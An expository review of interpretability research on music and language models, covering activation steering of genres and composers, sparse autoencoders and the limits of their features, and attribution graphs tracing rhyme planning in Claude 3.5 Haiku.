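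In YuE2, the 5 per cent of positions with the highest divergence account for 59 per cent of the total on average. For scores sampled with the tag, the expected sum of the divergences over all positions equals the divergence between the two distributions over whole scores. Yu and colleagues use this equality to justify their weights, but they calculated the weights on scores written without the tag, to which it doesn't strictly apply. The weights may still be a good approximation.

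For each neuron and head, the researchers took the difference in activation with and without the tag, using the same score in both runs, and averaged it with these weights. They did the same for the residual stream to get a direction *d* for each genre. If *δ* is a neuron's average difference and *u* its list of outgoing weights, the neuron's score is

*δ* (*u* · *d*).

A neuron scores highly if the tag changes its activation and this change pushes the stream towards the genre. Heads get a similar score.

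Yu and colleagues kept the 392 neurons and 168 heads with the highest scores for each genre. They chose a set of the same size for the music-token stage, but used a simpler average over the first 128 positions. They fixed the total in advance at ten components for each of the 56 blocks in the network's 28 layers, so it is not an estimate of how many components a genre needs. The selection includes only 0.23 per cent of the neurons but more than a third of the heads, because YuE2 has only 16 heads per layer.

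### Switching the components off and driving them

Setting the 392 neurons to zero throughout the score, while keeping the tag, moved the model's predictions about 80 per cent as far from the tagged predictions as removing the tag did. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the selected neurons matter for how YuE2 responds to a genre tag. However, the 80 per cent measures only distance, and predictions can move away from metal without becoming those the model would make with no tag. A separate measurement helps address this by showing that the ablation also reduced the activations' alignment with the genre direction, except for pop.

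Removing heads gives much weaker evidence. Zeroing the same number of random heads also changed the predictions substantially, so the damage isn't specific to the selected heads. The researchers also tried steering the model without a tag by adding the average differences to the heads. Doing this to a group of 14 to 28 heads reproduced more of the tag's effect than doing it to larger groups, so most of the 168 heads may be unnecessary for steering.

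In the main test, the researchers gave the model the 15 test lyrics and no style text. At every step of the score, they added half the average difference, *δ*/2, to the activations of the selected components. They also steered the music tokens. Each method produced 150 songs, using five genres and two random seeds per lyric. A song counted as a hit if the judge placed it in the target genre.

| Method | Hits according to CLAP | Hits according to Gemini |
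|---|---|---|
| No style text, no steering | 30 | 30 |
| Random components | 34 | 33 |
| Components and direction from the start of the score | 73 | 84 |
| Equal average over the first 128 positions | 90 | 79 |
| Style text | 113 | 111 |
| Ordinary steering of the residual stream | 118 | 120 |
| KL-weighted components | 133 | 126 |

The random components received a push of the same size in each layer, so the push itself doesn't explain the hits. The selected components also beat the style text according to both judges, mostly because the text often fails to produce metal or funk.

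The selected components' advantage over ordinary steering is less informative about components, because it came from more stable steering rather than greater accuracy in genre. With ordinary steering, 23 songs never reached a proper ending and counted as misses, compared with 4 for the selected components. Among the songs that finished, ordinary steering hit the target genre in 118 of 127 (93 per cent) and the selected components in 133 of 146 (91 per cent).

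To separate the effect of the KL weights from that of the choice of components, the researchers also added the weighted direction straight to the residual stream, without selecting any neurons or heads. In a smaller test of 70 songs, this gave 60 hits according to CLAP and 50 according to Gemini, compared with 65 and 58 for the selected components. Much of the success therefore seems to come from having a good direction. The steering results alone are only modest evidence that these particular components matter, and the neuron ablation is better evidence.

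The researchers had also used both judges, Gemini and CLAP, to choose the songs from which they derived the directions. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini is therefore not fully independent, and the same applies to CLAP. People would be a better check, but only eleven have taken part so far. Excluding pop, they rated how well the songs fitted their genre at 3.79 out of 5 for the style text, 3.63 for the selected components and 1.70 for no style at all. These ratings clearly show that steering works for human listeners too, but not that it works better than text. For funk, the components got 25 hits from CLAP and the text 13, while listeners rated the components 3.18 and the text 4.09. With so few listeners this may be chance, but it is a reason not to rely on CLAP's ranking of the two methods.

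Steering can also produce a hit without having all the same effects as the tag. YuE2 wrote 93 per cent of the metal scores in the test in D♯ minor when given the tag, but half of them in C♯ minor when steered. With steering, it also wrote no blues songs in 6/8. Both methods changed the instruments in much the same way.

### How a fixed push can control a changing pattern

It may seem puzzling that the same push at every step can control a style whose direction keeps changing. Part of the answer is that one vector can have a lot in common with several perpendicular ones. Suppose that the tag's effects at different positions are equally large and all perpendicular to one another. A weighted average of them has a cosine of

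*w*ᵢ/√(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + …)

with the effect at position *i*, where *w*ᵢ is that position's weight. An equal average over 128 positions has a cosine of only 0.09 with each effect. If instead three positions have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the others have none, the cosines with those three are 0.88, 0.44 and 0.15. A fixed push can therefore be close to the right one at the few positions where the tag matters most. This fits the finding that KL weights worked much better than equal weights.

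The score also preserves early decisions. Once the model has written a minor key and a slow tempo into it, every later step takes them as input, even if steering has stopped. This is presumably why a score written with the tag often leads to the right genre even when the later stages have no tag.

Repeating the push also keeps its influence from fading as a song goes on. In the first 30 seconds of the songs, the text got 123 hits and the selected components got 122. In the middle 20 seconds, the text got only 93 while the components got 126, so the influence of the text seems to fade.

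The push also acts at positions where it is unhelpful, which limits how strong it can be. In a small trial, doubling it to the full difference *δ* made the scores about twice as long and left some songs unfinished. Doubling it again corrupted every header. The push could instead change during the song. *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* (2025) does this in MusicGen, with schedules that can apply different directions at different times.

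Even a perfect push would not show what the components do. Yu and colleagues call their selection a circuit, but they have not yet traced how information flows between its parts. A selected neuron might respond to the word "metal" in the tag, make minor keys more likely or keep the tempo steady, and we could not tell which from its score. Some of the 168 heads may copy the tag's influence forward whatever the tag is.

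The method may also need adjusting for each attribute. Yu and colleagues repeated the analysis for male and female voices, keeping the score fixed. Nearly all of the remaining effect arose in the music-token stage, and the direction was fairly stable after the first position. But steering with an average over 128 positions gave only 34 hits out of 64, compared with 32 without steering and 41 with a text description. Steering with components and a direction taken from the first position gave 38. The direction also depended strongly on the wording of the description, so a direction derived from the words "Bob Dylan" might differ from one derived from a description of how he sounds.

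### From genres to individual composers

Five genres chosen to be distinct are easier to locate in a model than one musician's style. The experiment also gave YuE2 finished lyrics, so it did not test the verbal side of imitating Dylan.

Jiang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Composer Vector*, come closer to individual style. They steered two models that write scores, NotaGen and ChatMusician, towards the styles of eleven classical composers. For each composer, they ran the model on real pieces with a prompt naming the composer, and averaged the residual stream at the last token. They then added this average at one deep layer while the model wrote, skipping tokens such as bar lines so that the score stayed readable. They chose the layer by how well it separated the composers, without a causal test.

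To judge the results, the researchers trained a classifier that named the right composer for 89 per cent of real test pieces. When they prompted NotaGen for Bach and added Mozart's vector, the classifier's probability for Mozart rose from 5.9 to 14.0 per cent. In nearly nine out of ten of the 121 combinations of prompt and vector, the output moved towards the composer whose vector they had added.

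A vector can move the output towards a composer's style without making it sound like that composer. The classifier's probability for Mozart was still only 14 per cent. Haydn's vector never brought his probability above 4 per cent in either model, even when the prompt also named him. The strongest results were for Bach in ChatMusician, where his vector raised his probability from 23.0 to 53.4 per cent with a prompt for Chopin. With a prompt for Haydn, however, Bach's probability was already 63.6 per cent, and adding his vector lowered it to 36.7 per cent.

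Some of these failures may come from how Jiang and colleagues build the vectors. Each vector is a plain average rather than a difference, so it includes whatever the model represents for classical scores in general, and may also include the period or the type of piece. A vector from Chopin's piano music could push the model towards Romantic piano music without capturing what distinguishes Chopin from Schumann. Isolating an individual style would require comparing composers who wrote similar pieces at about the same time.

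Composer vectors are evidence that a single direction can make a score somewhat more like a particular person's music. Jiang and colleagues didn't trace which components write that direction, so the vectors don't locate the style in any neurons or attention heads.

### Harmony, instruments and tempo

Simpler musical concepts may be easier to locate. Silberschein, Wei and Rott Shaham (2026), in *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable*, studied how a model called Aria ends phrases in Bach's chorales. These phrases often end with a dominant chord, which creates tension, followed by the tonic, or home chord. The researchers stopped each chorale just before the final chord and lowered one note of the dominant by a semitone. In major-key chorales, this change reduced the share of continuations that went to the tonic from 87.5 to 51.4 per cent.

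They then ran the model on the original chorale, but at the last token before the continuation, they copied in the residual stream from the altered version, one layer at a time. Copying at layers 0 to 5 had little effect. From layer 6 onwards, the continuation increasingly followed the altered chorale.

"Localized" in the title therefore refers to a broad range of layers, from the middle of the network to the end. Copying the whole stream transfers everything that earlier layers have added to it, so the growing effect shows by which layer the information about the altered chord has reached the last token, but not which layer computed the chord's harmonic meaning.

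Reading and steering also gave different results here. A probe could tell major from minor with up to 82.1 per cent accuracy in the middle layers. Steering along that probe's direction made the model avoid the tonic, but the new chords followed no clear pattern. Directions from a probe for the exact key worked better. Steering at layer 12 alone shifted 76 of 118 endings towards the minor key with the same home note, as from C major to C minor. Moving from C major to A minor was harder, probably because these keys share all their notes and the model represents them similarly.

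The narrowest localization comes from models that generate audio directly. Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026), in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, tested three diffusion models, including ACE-Step. They paired prompts that differed in one respect, such as "violin" and "trumpet", then generated music from one prompt while giving a single cross-attention layer the keys and values from the other. A layer's impact is how much change this produces, where 0 means no change and 1 means as much change as replacing the prompt in every layer.

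In ACE-Step, layer 8 had an average impact of 0.49 and layer 7 of 0.29, while almost all the other 22 layers were below 0.04. Steering only these two layers changed the music more precisely than steering all 24. Steering only the other 22 had little effect or the opposite of the intended effect. In a listening test, people preferred the two-layer version of ordinary steering for how seamlessly it introduced a change, by 47 to 15 per cent, with the rest undecided.

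The same two layers control instruments, voices, tempo, mood and genre, so they are not specific to jazz or to violins. Staniszewski and colleagues tested only cross-attention layers, the only layers that bring the text prompt into the audio, so they found where the prompt's instructions take effect. The ability to make a violin sound like a violin could still be spread over the self-attention and feed-forward layers, which they leave to future work.

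Control may be less concentrated in a model that takes no text prompt. In *Latent Space Disentanglement via Activation Steering for Interpretable Attribute Control*, Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues (2026) steered the pitch and length of notes in one such model, the Multitrack Music Transformer, which continues a score. Steering every layer worked better overall than steering one layer or a selected group. Note length was easiest to read at layer 2, but steering affected it most at layers 8 to 11. The directions used to steer pitch and length also overlapped, with an average cosine of 0.49 in absolute value, so steering one affected the other. Subtracting the overlap before steering both at once raised the success rate only from 85.2 to 88.5 per cent.

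## Splitting activations into features, and how far the features can be trusted

Researchers who use probes or steering must decide in advance what to look for. Jiang and colleagues, for example, needed pieces labelled "Bach" before they could compute a direction for Bach. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of second network that Tiwari and colleagues used to split activations into features, needs no such labels, because researchers work out afterwards what each feature responds to. If a music model packs thousands of concepts into 2,048 numbers by superposition, the autoencoder should ideally have a separate feature for each concept, perhaps including one for an individual musician.

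### How a sparse autoencoder works

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe an earlier attempt to avoid the problem by training models without superposition. They forced the models to keep very few neurons active at a time, in the extreme case only one, but single neurons still responded to several unrelated things. To explain why, they imagine a neuron that is either on or off and four equally common inputs, A to D, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

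They then left the model as it was and trained an autoencoder on its activations. The encoder turns a list of activations *x* into a longer list of feature strengths,

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*) + *c*),

and the decoder uses these to rebuild the activations:

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is the direction of one feature and has length 1, *W*ₑ contains the encoder's weights, and *b* and *c* are lists of adjustable constants. Training minimizes

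*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many features, and *λ* sets the balance between them. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the directions long and the strengths small.

The triangle of three styles in two neurons shows what the penalty does. Suppose an autoencoder has learned the directions for Dylan (1, 0), Bach (−0.5, 0.87) and Parker (−0.5, −0.87), and the activations are (−0.4, 0.7), which is Bach at a strength of 0.8. Setting Bach to 0.8 and the others to zero rebuilds the activations. Adding 0.5 to all three styles, which gives 0.5 of Dylan, 1.3 of Bach and 0.5 of Parker, rebuilds them too, because equal amounts of the three cancel out. Both have the same reconstruction error, but with *λ* = 0.2 the penalty is 0.16 for Bach alone and 0.46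 for the mixture, so training favours Bach alone.

The loss is lowest when Bach is set to 0.7. The squared error is then 0.01 and the penalty 0.14, for a total of 0.15. An encoder can produce this result by multiplying the activations by each direction, subtracting 0.1 and replacing negative numbers with zero. The missing 0.1 is called shrinkage, and it is a side effect of the penalty. TopK autoencoders avoid it by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* strongest features for each input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each feature.

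Inputs that combine features are harder to split. If Dylan and Bach are both present at full strength, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the same encoder gives each style only 0.4. A slower method that searches for the combination with the lowest loss would give each 0.8. Bricken and colleagues still preferred the simple encoder, partly because it can process very large datasets and partly because a stronger method might recover features that the model's own layers cannot access.

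They tested the method on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion lists of activations, and argue that the typical feature is interpretable. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) took a similar approach around the same time. In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI applied it to GPT-4. Related networks now supply the features for attribution graphs, which trace how one feature influences another.

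### Features in MusicGen

Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, trained autoencoders on MusicGen. They ran about 160,000 clips, most of them about ten seconds long, through a large and a small version of the model and recorded the residual stream at five layers of each. They used no text prompts, so the features describe how MusicGen represents music rather than how it responds to a genre or a name. For each layer, they trained four TopK autoencoders, one for each combination of size (4 or 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions) and number of features active at once (32 or 100).

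They kept a feature only if it was active in 1 to 25 per cent of the clips in a validation set. This left 4,697 features from 40 autoencoders. Only 170 came from the small model, while 2,344 came from a single autoencoder on the second layer of the large one. Different autoencoders can find the same musical concept, so the total isn't a count of distinct concepts. For example, three autoencoders on the same layer each found a feature for distorted rock.

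To label a feature, the researchers gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the ten clips that activated the feature most and asked what they had in common. They also used existing audio classifiers to suggest tags for genre, mood and instrument, then used CLAP to score how well the labels matched the clips. In the large model, labels for features in later layers tended to match better.

Eighty people also checked the labels. For each of ten features, a participant heard three clips, chose the most suitable label from a list and rated their confidence in it. The average rating was 3.96 out of 5 for the classifiers' tags and 3.19 for Gemini's labels. The participants heard only clips chosen to represent the feature, so a label such as "harpsichord" could get a high rating even if most harpsichord music didn't activate the feature.

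Some features matched categories that musicians already use, such as taiko drums, hardstyle techno, rock guitar solos and Baroque harpsichord. The harpsichord feature also responded to Baroque string writing, so it seems to represent a style as well as an instrument. Other features were coherent but had no established name. One responded to assorted electronic beeps, one to single sustained notes on any instrument, one to wavering bell-like sounds, and one to sentimental pop piano with the rigid timing of a computer performance. Singh and colleagues labelled these eight examples by hand. The familiar ones are mostly instruments and genres, so they give little evidence about whether MusicGen has features for music-theory concepts such as cadences.

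For simple properties of sound, researchers can avoid verbal labels. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) fitted linear maps from features to pitch, loudness and timbre, and used the maps to follow how these properties develop while DiffRhythm generates a song.

Singh and colleagues also steered MusicGen with its features. They gave it the prompt "Simple melody" and added one feature's direction to the stream, scaled by the feature's highest activation. This moved the output closer to the feature's top ten clips, as measured by CLAP, for 268 of 1,071 features, or 25 per cent. The figure ranged from 15 to 35 per cent across autoencoders. This is a weak result, because arbitrary changes to the audio might increase the similarity about half the time. The added direction may have been too strong for most features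 and damaged the music.

A listening test gave better evidence for the most successful features. In 100 trials, ten people heard an example of a feature's target sound and three generated clips: one without steering, one steered by the feature, and one steered by a random direction of the same size. They matched the feature's clip to the example 66 times and each of the other two 17 times. The trials drew only on the 50 features that steered best, so the test shows that some features control what people hear but doesn't measure how many do.

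The study reports no feature for a particular musician, but its design made one hard to find. A feature that responded to just one musician would have passed the filter only if that musician's work made up at least 1 per cent of the validation clips. The classifiers had tags for genres, moods and instruments but not for artists, and the examples in the instructions to Gemini were of the same general kinds. MusicGen could therefore have a Dylan feature that is not among the 4,697.

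### The work and the performance

*Dual-Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Features of Musical Interpretation* (2026) comes closer to isolating individual musicians' styles. An ordinary sparse autoencoder mixes features of a song with features of how someone plays it. The paper's autoencoder has two branches, both trained on MusicGen's residual stream using rough labels for the work in each recording. One branch represents what identifies the work, and the other represents how performances of it vary. For example, the recordings of "Mr. Tambourine Man" by Dylan and by the Byrds should have similar features in the first branch and different ones in the second.

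The researchers used recordings of classical works, jazz standards and covers of pop songs. They gave the autoencoder no performers' names, but the performance branch still developed structure related to who was playing. Steering along that branch's directions could change who seemed to be playing without changing the work.

That is evidence that a group of directions carries information about performers, which is a weaker finding than one feature for one pianist. Recordings by the same performer also tend to share instruments, studios and decades, which could account for part of the structure. Much of what makes a song Dylanesque, including his choice of words, rhymes and melodies, belongs to the work. The method should therefore assign it to the other branch rather than the performance branch, together with everything else that distinguishes one song from another.

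### Concepts that take twelve features

Even a concept that a model represents well may have no feature of its own. In *From Isolated Feature to Orbits*, Lin and Xia (2026) looked for groups of related features in MuQ and MusicFM, two models that analyse music but don't generate it. They trained one autoencoder on the original recordings, another on the recordings shifted up by one semitone, and a third on the recordings shifted up by two. They required all three to use the same numbered features at the same moment in the music. If feature 7 responds to C major chords in the first autoencoder, feature 7 in the second should respond to C♯ major chords.

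The next step is to find the feature in the first autoencoder whose direction is closest to that of feature 7 in the second, which should be the first autoencoder's feature for C♯ major. Repeating the procedure leads to D major and so on. For major chords, the path returned to its starting point after twelve features, one for each root, and minor chords formed another such ring. The semitone order comes from the method, but the method did not force the path to close after exactly twelve steps. Once a researcher has labelled one feature in a ring, they can infer the labels of the others.

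A third ring tracks the key in an unexpected way. In a piece in B♭ major, one of its features is active when the chord's root is E♭, the fourth note of the scale. In minor keys, the ring usually follows the major key with the same notes. This is consistent with the difficulty Silberschein and colleagues had steering Aria from C major to A minor.

The general concept of a major chord is what the twelve features in the first ring have in common, and no single one of them stands for it. Dylan's style could similarly be a characteristic combination of features for phrasing, imagery and voice, with no feature for Dylan himself. Someone who searched the list for a single Dylan feature would then find nothing, even if the model could imitate him well.

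### Features that split

A longer list can also divide a concept into several features. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders of increasing size on the same activations. In one example from notes on *Towards Monosemanticity*, a small autoencoder had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while a larger one had three, each with a subtler role. Similarly, one feature for Dylan might become separate features for his protest songs, his electric period and his gospel albums. Each could be useful, but the number of Dylan features would depend on the list size the researcher chose.

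The usual reply is that the new features form families, so a larger dictionary describes the same thing in more detail. That is plausible for base64, but it doesn't make any one dictionary size correct. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), Leask and colleagues found that features vary with dictionary size and concluded that the features aren't canonical units of analysis. Some newer designs train one autoencoder to work at several levels of detail at once, which makes the choice of size less important but doesn't remove it.

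### What the reconstruction leaves out

Researchers measure reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the variance of the activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a value of 0.85 for a JumpReLU autoencoder on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The unexplained 15 per cent could be mostly noise, or it could contain the features a researcher is looking for.

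Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders that score well also find the right features. They made artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, all with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. In the more realistic version of the test, the most common features could be about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. All four kinds explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the features they found were among the most frequent.

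This is a serious problem for finding a musician's style, because any one musician accounts for a tiny part of a model's training data. The test is somewhat harsher than the conditions in Gemma, though. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the typical false reading is √(20/100), or about 0.45, compared with about 0.26 for the autoencoders on Gemma, which used about 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions. But crowding doesn't fully explain the failures. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them from equally crowded activations, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200. The activations contained enough information to recover the features, but most of the methods found a different way to rebuild the activations.

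A larger dictionary usually leaves less unexplained. It also splits features further, so researchers can't reduce one problem without adding to the other.

### Different features from different runs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations, changing only the random starting weights. When autoencoders with about 131,000 features were trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs. TopK autoencoders were less consistent than those with the older penalty. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

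Gerasimov and colleagues examined which features fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few were in between. The average is higher than in Llama, which may be because the dictionary is smaller, though the model and the kind of activation also differ.

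Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers removed more unstable features to compensate for those features being active less often. Removing stable features also did far more damage to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstructions replaced the real activations. Automatic labels mentioned word fragments for 38.9 per cent of unstable features and 11.3 per cent of stable ones, and phrases for 4.1 per cent of unstable features and 32.0 per cent of stable ones.

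Gerasimov and colleagues argue that even the unstable features reflect something real, because their individual directions change between runs but together occupy a similar region of the activation space. An autoencoder can describe the same region with different sets of axes, much as one can describe two musical styles using the axes of two neurons or those axes rotated by 45 degrees. The overlap between runs is less striking given the region's size. By the researchers' measure, the unstable features span about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, and even a random region of that size would capture about 60 per cent of an arbitrary direction.

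These results make repeated training a sensible check. A researcher would have little reason to consider a feature labelled "Dylan" part of the model if it appeared in only one run, but it would be more convincing if it appeared in dozens, as many of GPT-2's features do. In MusicGen, Singh and colleagues found a feature for distorted rock with three differently configured autoencoders, which is a small test of the same kind.

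### Autoencoders with random parts

Features can be easy to label even if an autoencoder has learned little about the model. Heap and colleagues, cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights and still got features with plausible automatic labels. Such a transformer has learned nothing, but its activations depend on the words it receives, so a feature can respond to related words.

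Korznikov and colleagues made the autoencoder itself partly random. In one baseline, they fixed all the feature directions at random values and trained only the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights. In a third, the "soft-frozen" one, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. They summarize the comparison with ordinary autoencoders as follows:

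| Test | Fully trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognizing a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one attribute of a fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For the second test, one language model described a feature from the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate it. For the last test, the researchers might transfer feature strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

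The results show that good scores on these tests don't establish that an autoencoder has found the model's real features, but they don't show that training is useless. The explained variance of 0.79 comes from the soft-frozen baseline, which has considerable room to learn, because a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting direction. With completely fixed directions, explained variance fell to 0.58, and the editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

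They also point out that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. The autoencoders on Gemma had 73,728 features, so a researcher who searched for the one that best separated Dylan's songs from other songs would almost certainly find one that looked promising. It would be convincing only if it also separated songs not used in the search, and did so better than the best feature from a partly random autoencoder.

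### Simpler methods for known concepts

Simpler methods have often worked better than features on practical tasks, although many researchers hoped features would be useful for these too. In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that linear probes on ordinary activations recognized harmful requests better than probes on sparse autoencoder features, and their team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. That year, Wu and colleagues found that simple baselines steered language models better than sparse autoencoders did. Korznikov and colleagues cite both findings among a growing number of negative results.

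A probe has some advantages in such a comparison. Researchers train it on labelled examples of the exact concept they want to recognize, and it can use the whole activation, including whatever an autoencoder fails to reconstruct. An autoencoder learns without labels, and its limited set of features has to cover everything in the data.

Defenders reply that sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding categories that no one had thought to label. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, a 2025 paper by Peng and colleagues that Singh and colleagues cite, takes this position. On this view, someone who already has a collection of Dylan's songs and wants to detect or imitate his style should start with a probe or an ordinary steering direction. An autoencoder is more useful for finding something like MusicGen's feature for sentimental pop piano with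 rigid timing, since few researchers would have thought to train a probe for it.

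## What has been traced inside large language models

Explaining how a model gets from a request for a song to the words of the song requires a map of which features activate which others, as well as a reliable list of features. Sparse autoencoders are a poor basis for such a map. A feature from an autoencoder usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, so its effect on the next feature is hard to calculate. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders as an alternative. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations at one place in a model, whereas a transcoder predicts a feed-forward block's output from its input, using a larger number of units, only a few of which are active at once.

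*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps that lead a model to a particular token. A companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Rhyming was one of the behaviours it traced.

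### Building an attribution graph

The method has five steps:

1. Train a replacement for the model's feed-forward blocks. Each feature of the replacement computes a weighted sum of the residual stream at its layer, and its activation is zero unless the sum exceeds a threshold. An active feature can add to the predicted output of the block in its own layer and in every later layer. As with an autoencoder, training penalizes both prediction errors and the use of many features.
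2. Run the original model on one prompt. Record how much each attention head copies from each position, the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream, and the gap between each block's real output and the predicted one. Keep all of these fixed from here on.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. With attention and rescaling fixed, a feature with activation *a* contributes *a* × *w* to a later feature, where *w* adds up all the direct paths between the two.
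4. Prune the graph by removing the features and connections that have little influence on the output token.
5. Suppress or activate groups of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In an invented example of the third step, a feature for words that rhyme with "grab it" has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 towards a "rabbit" feature. A feature for animals has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 towards the same feature. They contribute 1.2 and 1.0, and the gap between real and predicted outputs contributes −0.2, for a total of 2.0. This is above the example's threshold of 1.5, so the "rabbit" feature is active. Suppressing the rhyme feature would leave 0.8, below the threshold, so the "rabbit" feature would drop to zero.

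The largest replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, an average of 235 of them active at each token. Its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the features and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20 per cent, but the pruned graph can still have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers therefore sort related features into groups by hand.

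In a simple case, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut as well as the two-step route. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

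### What a graph leaves out

Because the method keeps attention fixed, a graph shows what information the heads moved but not why. In one multiple-choice example with three options, the model had to pick the year the Second World War ended. In the graph, the answer "B" came from a feature for tokens that follow "B". The graph did not show how the model identified option B as correct, because that part of the computation determines where the heads attend. Similarly, a graph of a Dylan imitation could show that information from the name "Dylan" reached the current position but not how the heads selected it.

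The gaps between real and predicted outputs appear in the graph as error nodes, which contribute to later features but are unexplained. They can dominate a graph. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

With the error nodes included, the replacement always gives exactly the same output as the original on the traced prompt. It is built to do so, which means the match isn't evidence that the graph is right. Without error nodes, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of a test set. The set contained only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. The researchers also changed features in the replacement, with error nodes included, and made the same changes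 in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over subsequent layers.

A graph can also be simpler than the computation it describes. For a prompt about Copenhagen, single-layer transcoders produced a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly strengthened each other. The replacement model whose features can write to many layers collapsed this repetition into early features. Its graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the original model if that model really uses the chain.

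Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. This work is not fully independent because Anthropic took part, but *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* is a replication by Goodfire, a separate company.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In the rhyme study, Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the line break, before the model had begun the second line. They had expected it to write most of the line before finding a rhyme. Features on the word "it" activated features for the word's ending sound, which in turn activated the features for "rabbit" and "habit".

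The researchers then tested whether the candidates affected the line. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a feature for "green", one position at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. The planned word also influenced the words before it. When they traced the word "like" in the middle of the line, they found that the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different transition that led to "habit".

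In a broader test, the researchers activated either the "rabbit" or the "green" feature in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. The original lines would rarely have ended in those words, so this is strong evidence that the features control the ending. But the test doesn't show how the model finds a rhyme. After a line ending in "light", the model originally ended the next line with "night". With the "green" feature active, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. One of the study's listed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word.

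Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or the replacement model may lack features for some of the planned words. The graphs also don't show how attention heads carry information about the sound of the first line to the line break. Removing certain heads in Llama and Qwen damages rhyming, and those heads may do something like this, but they are in different models and nobody has connected the two results.

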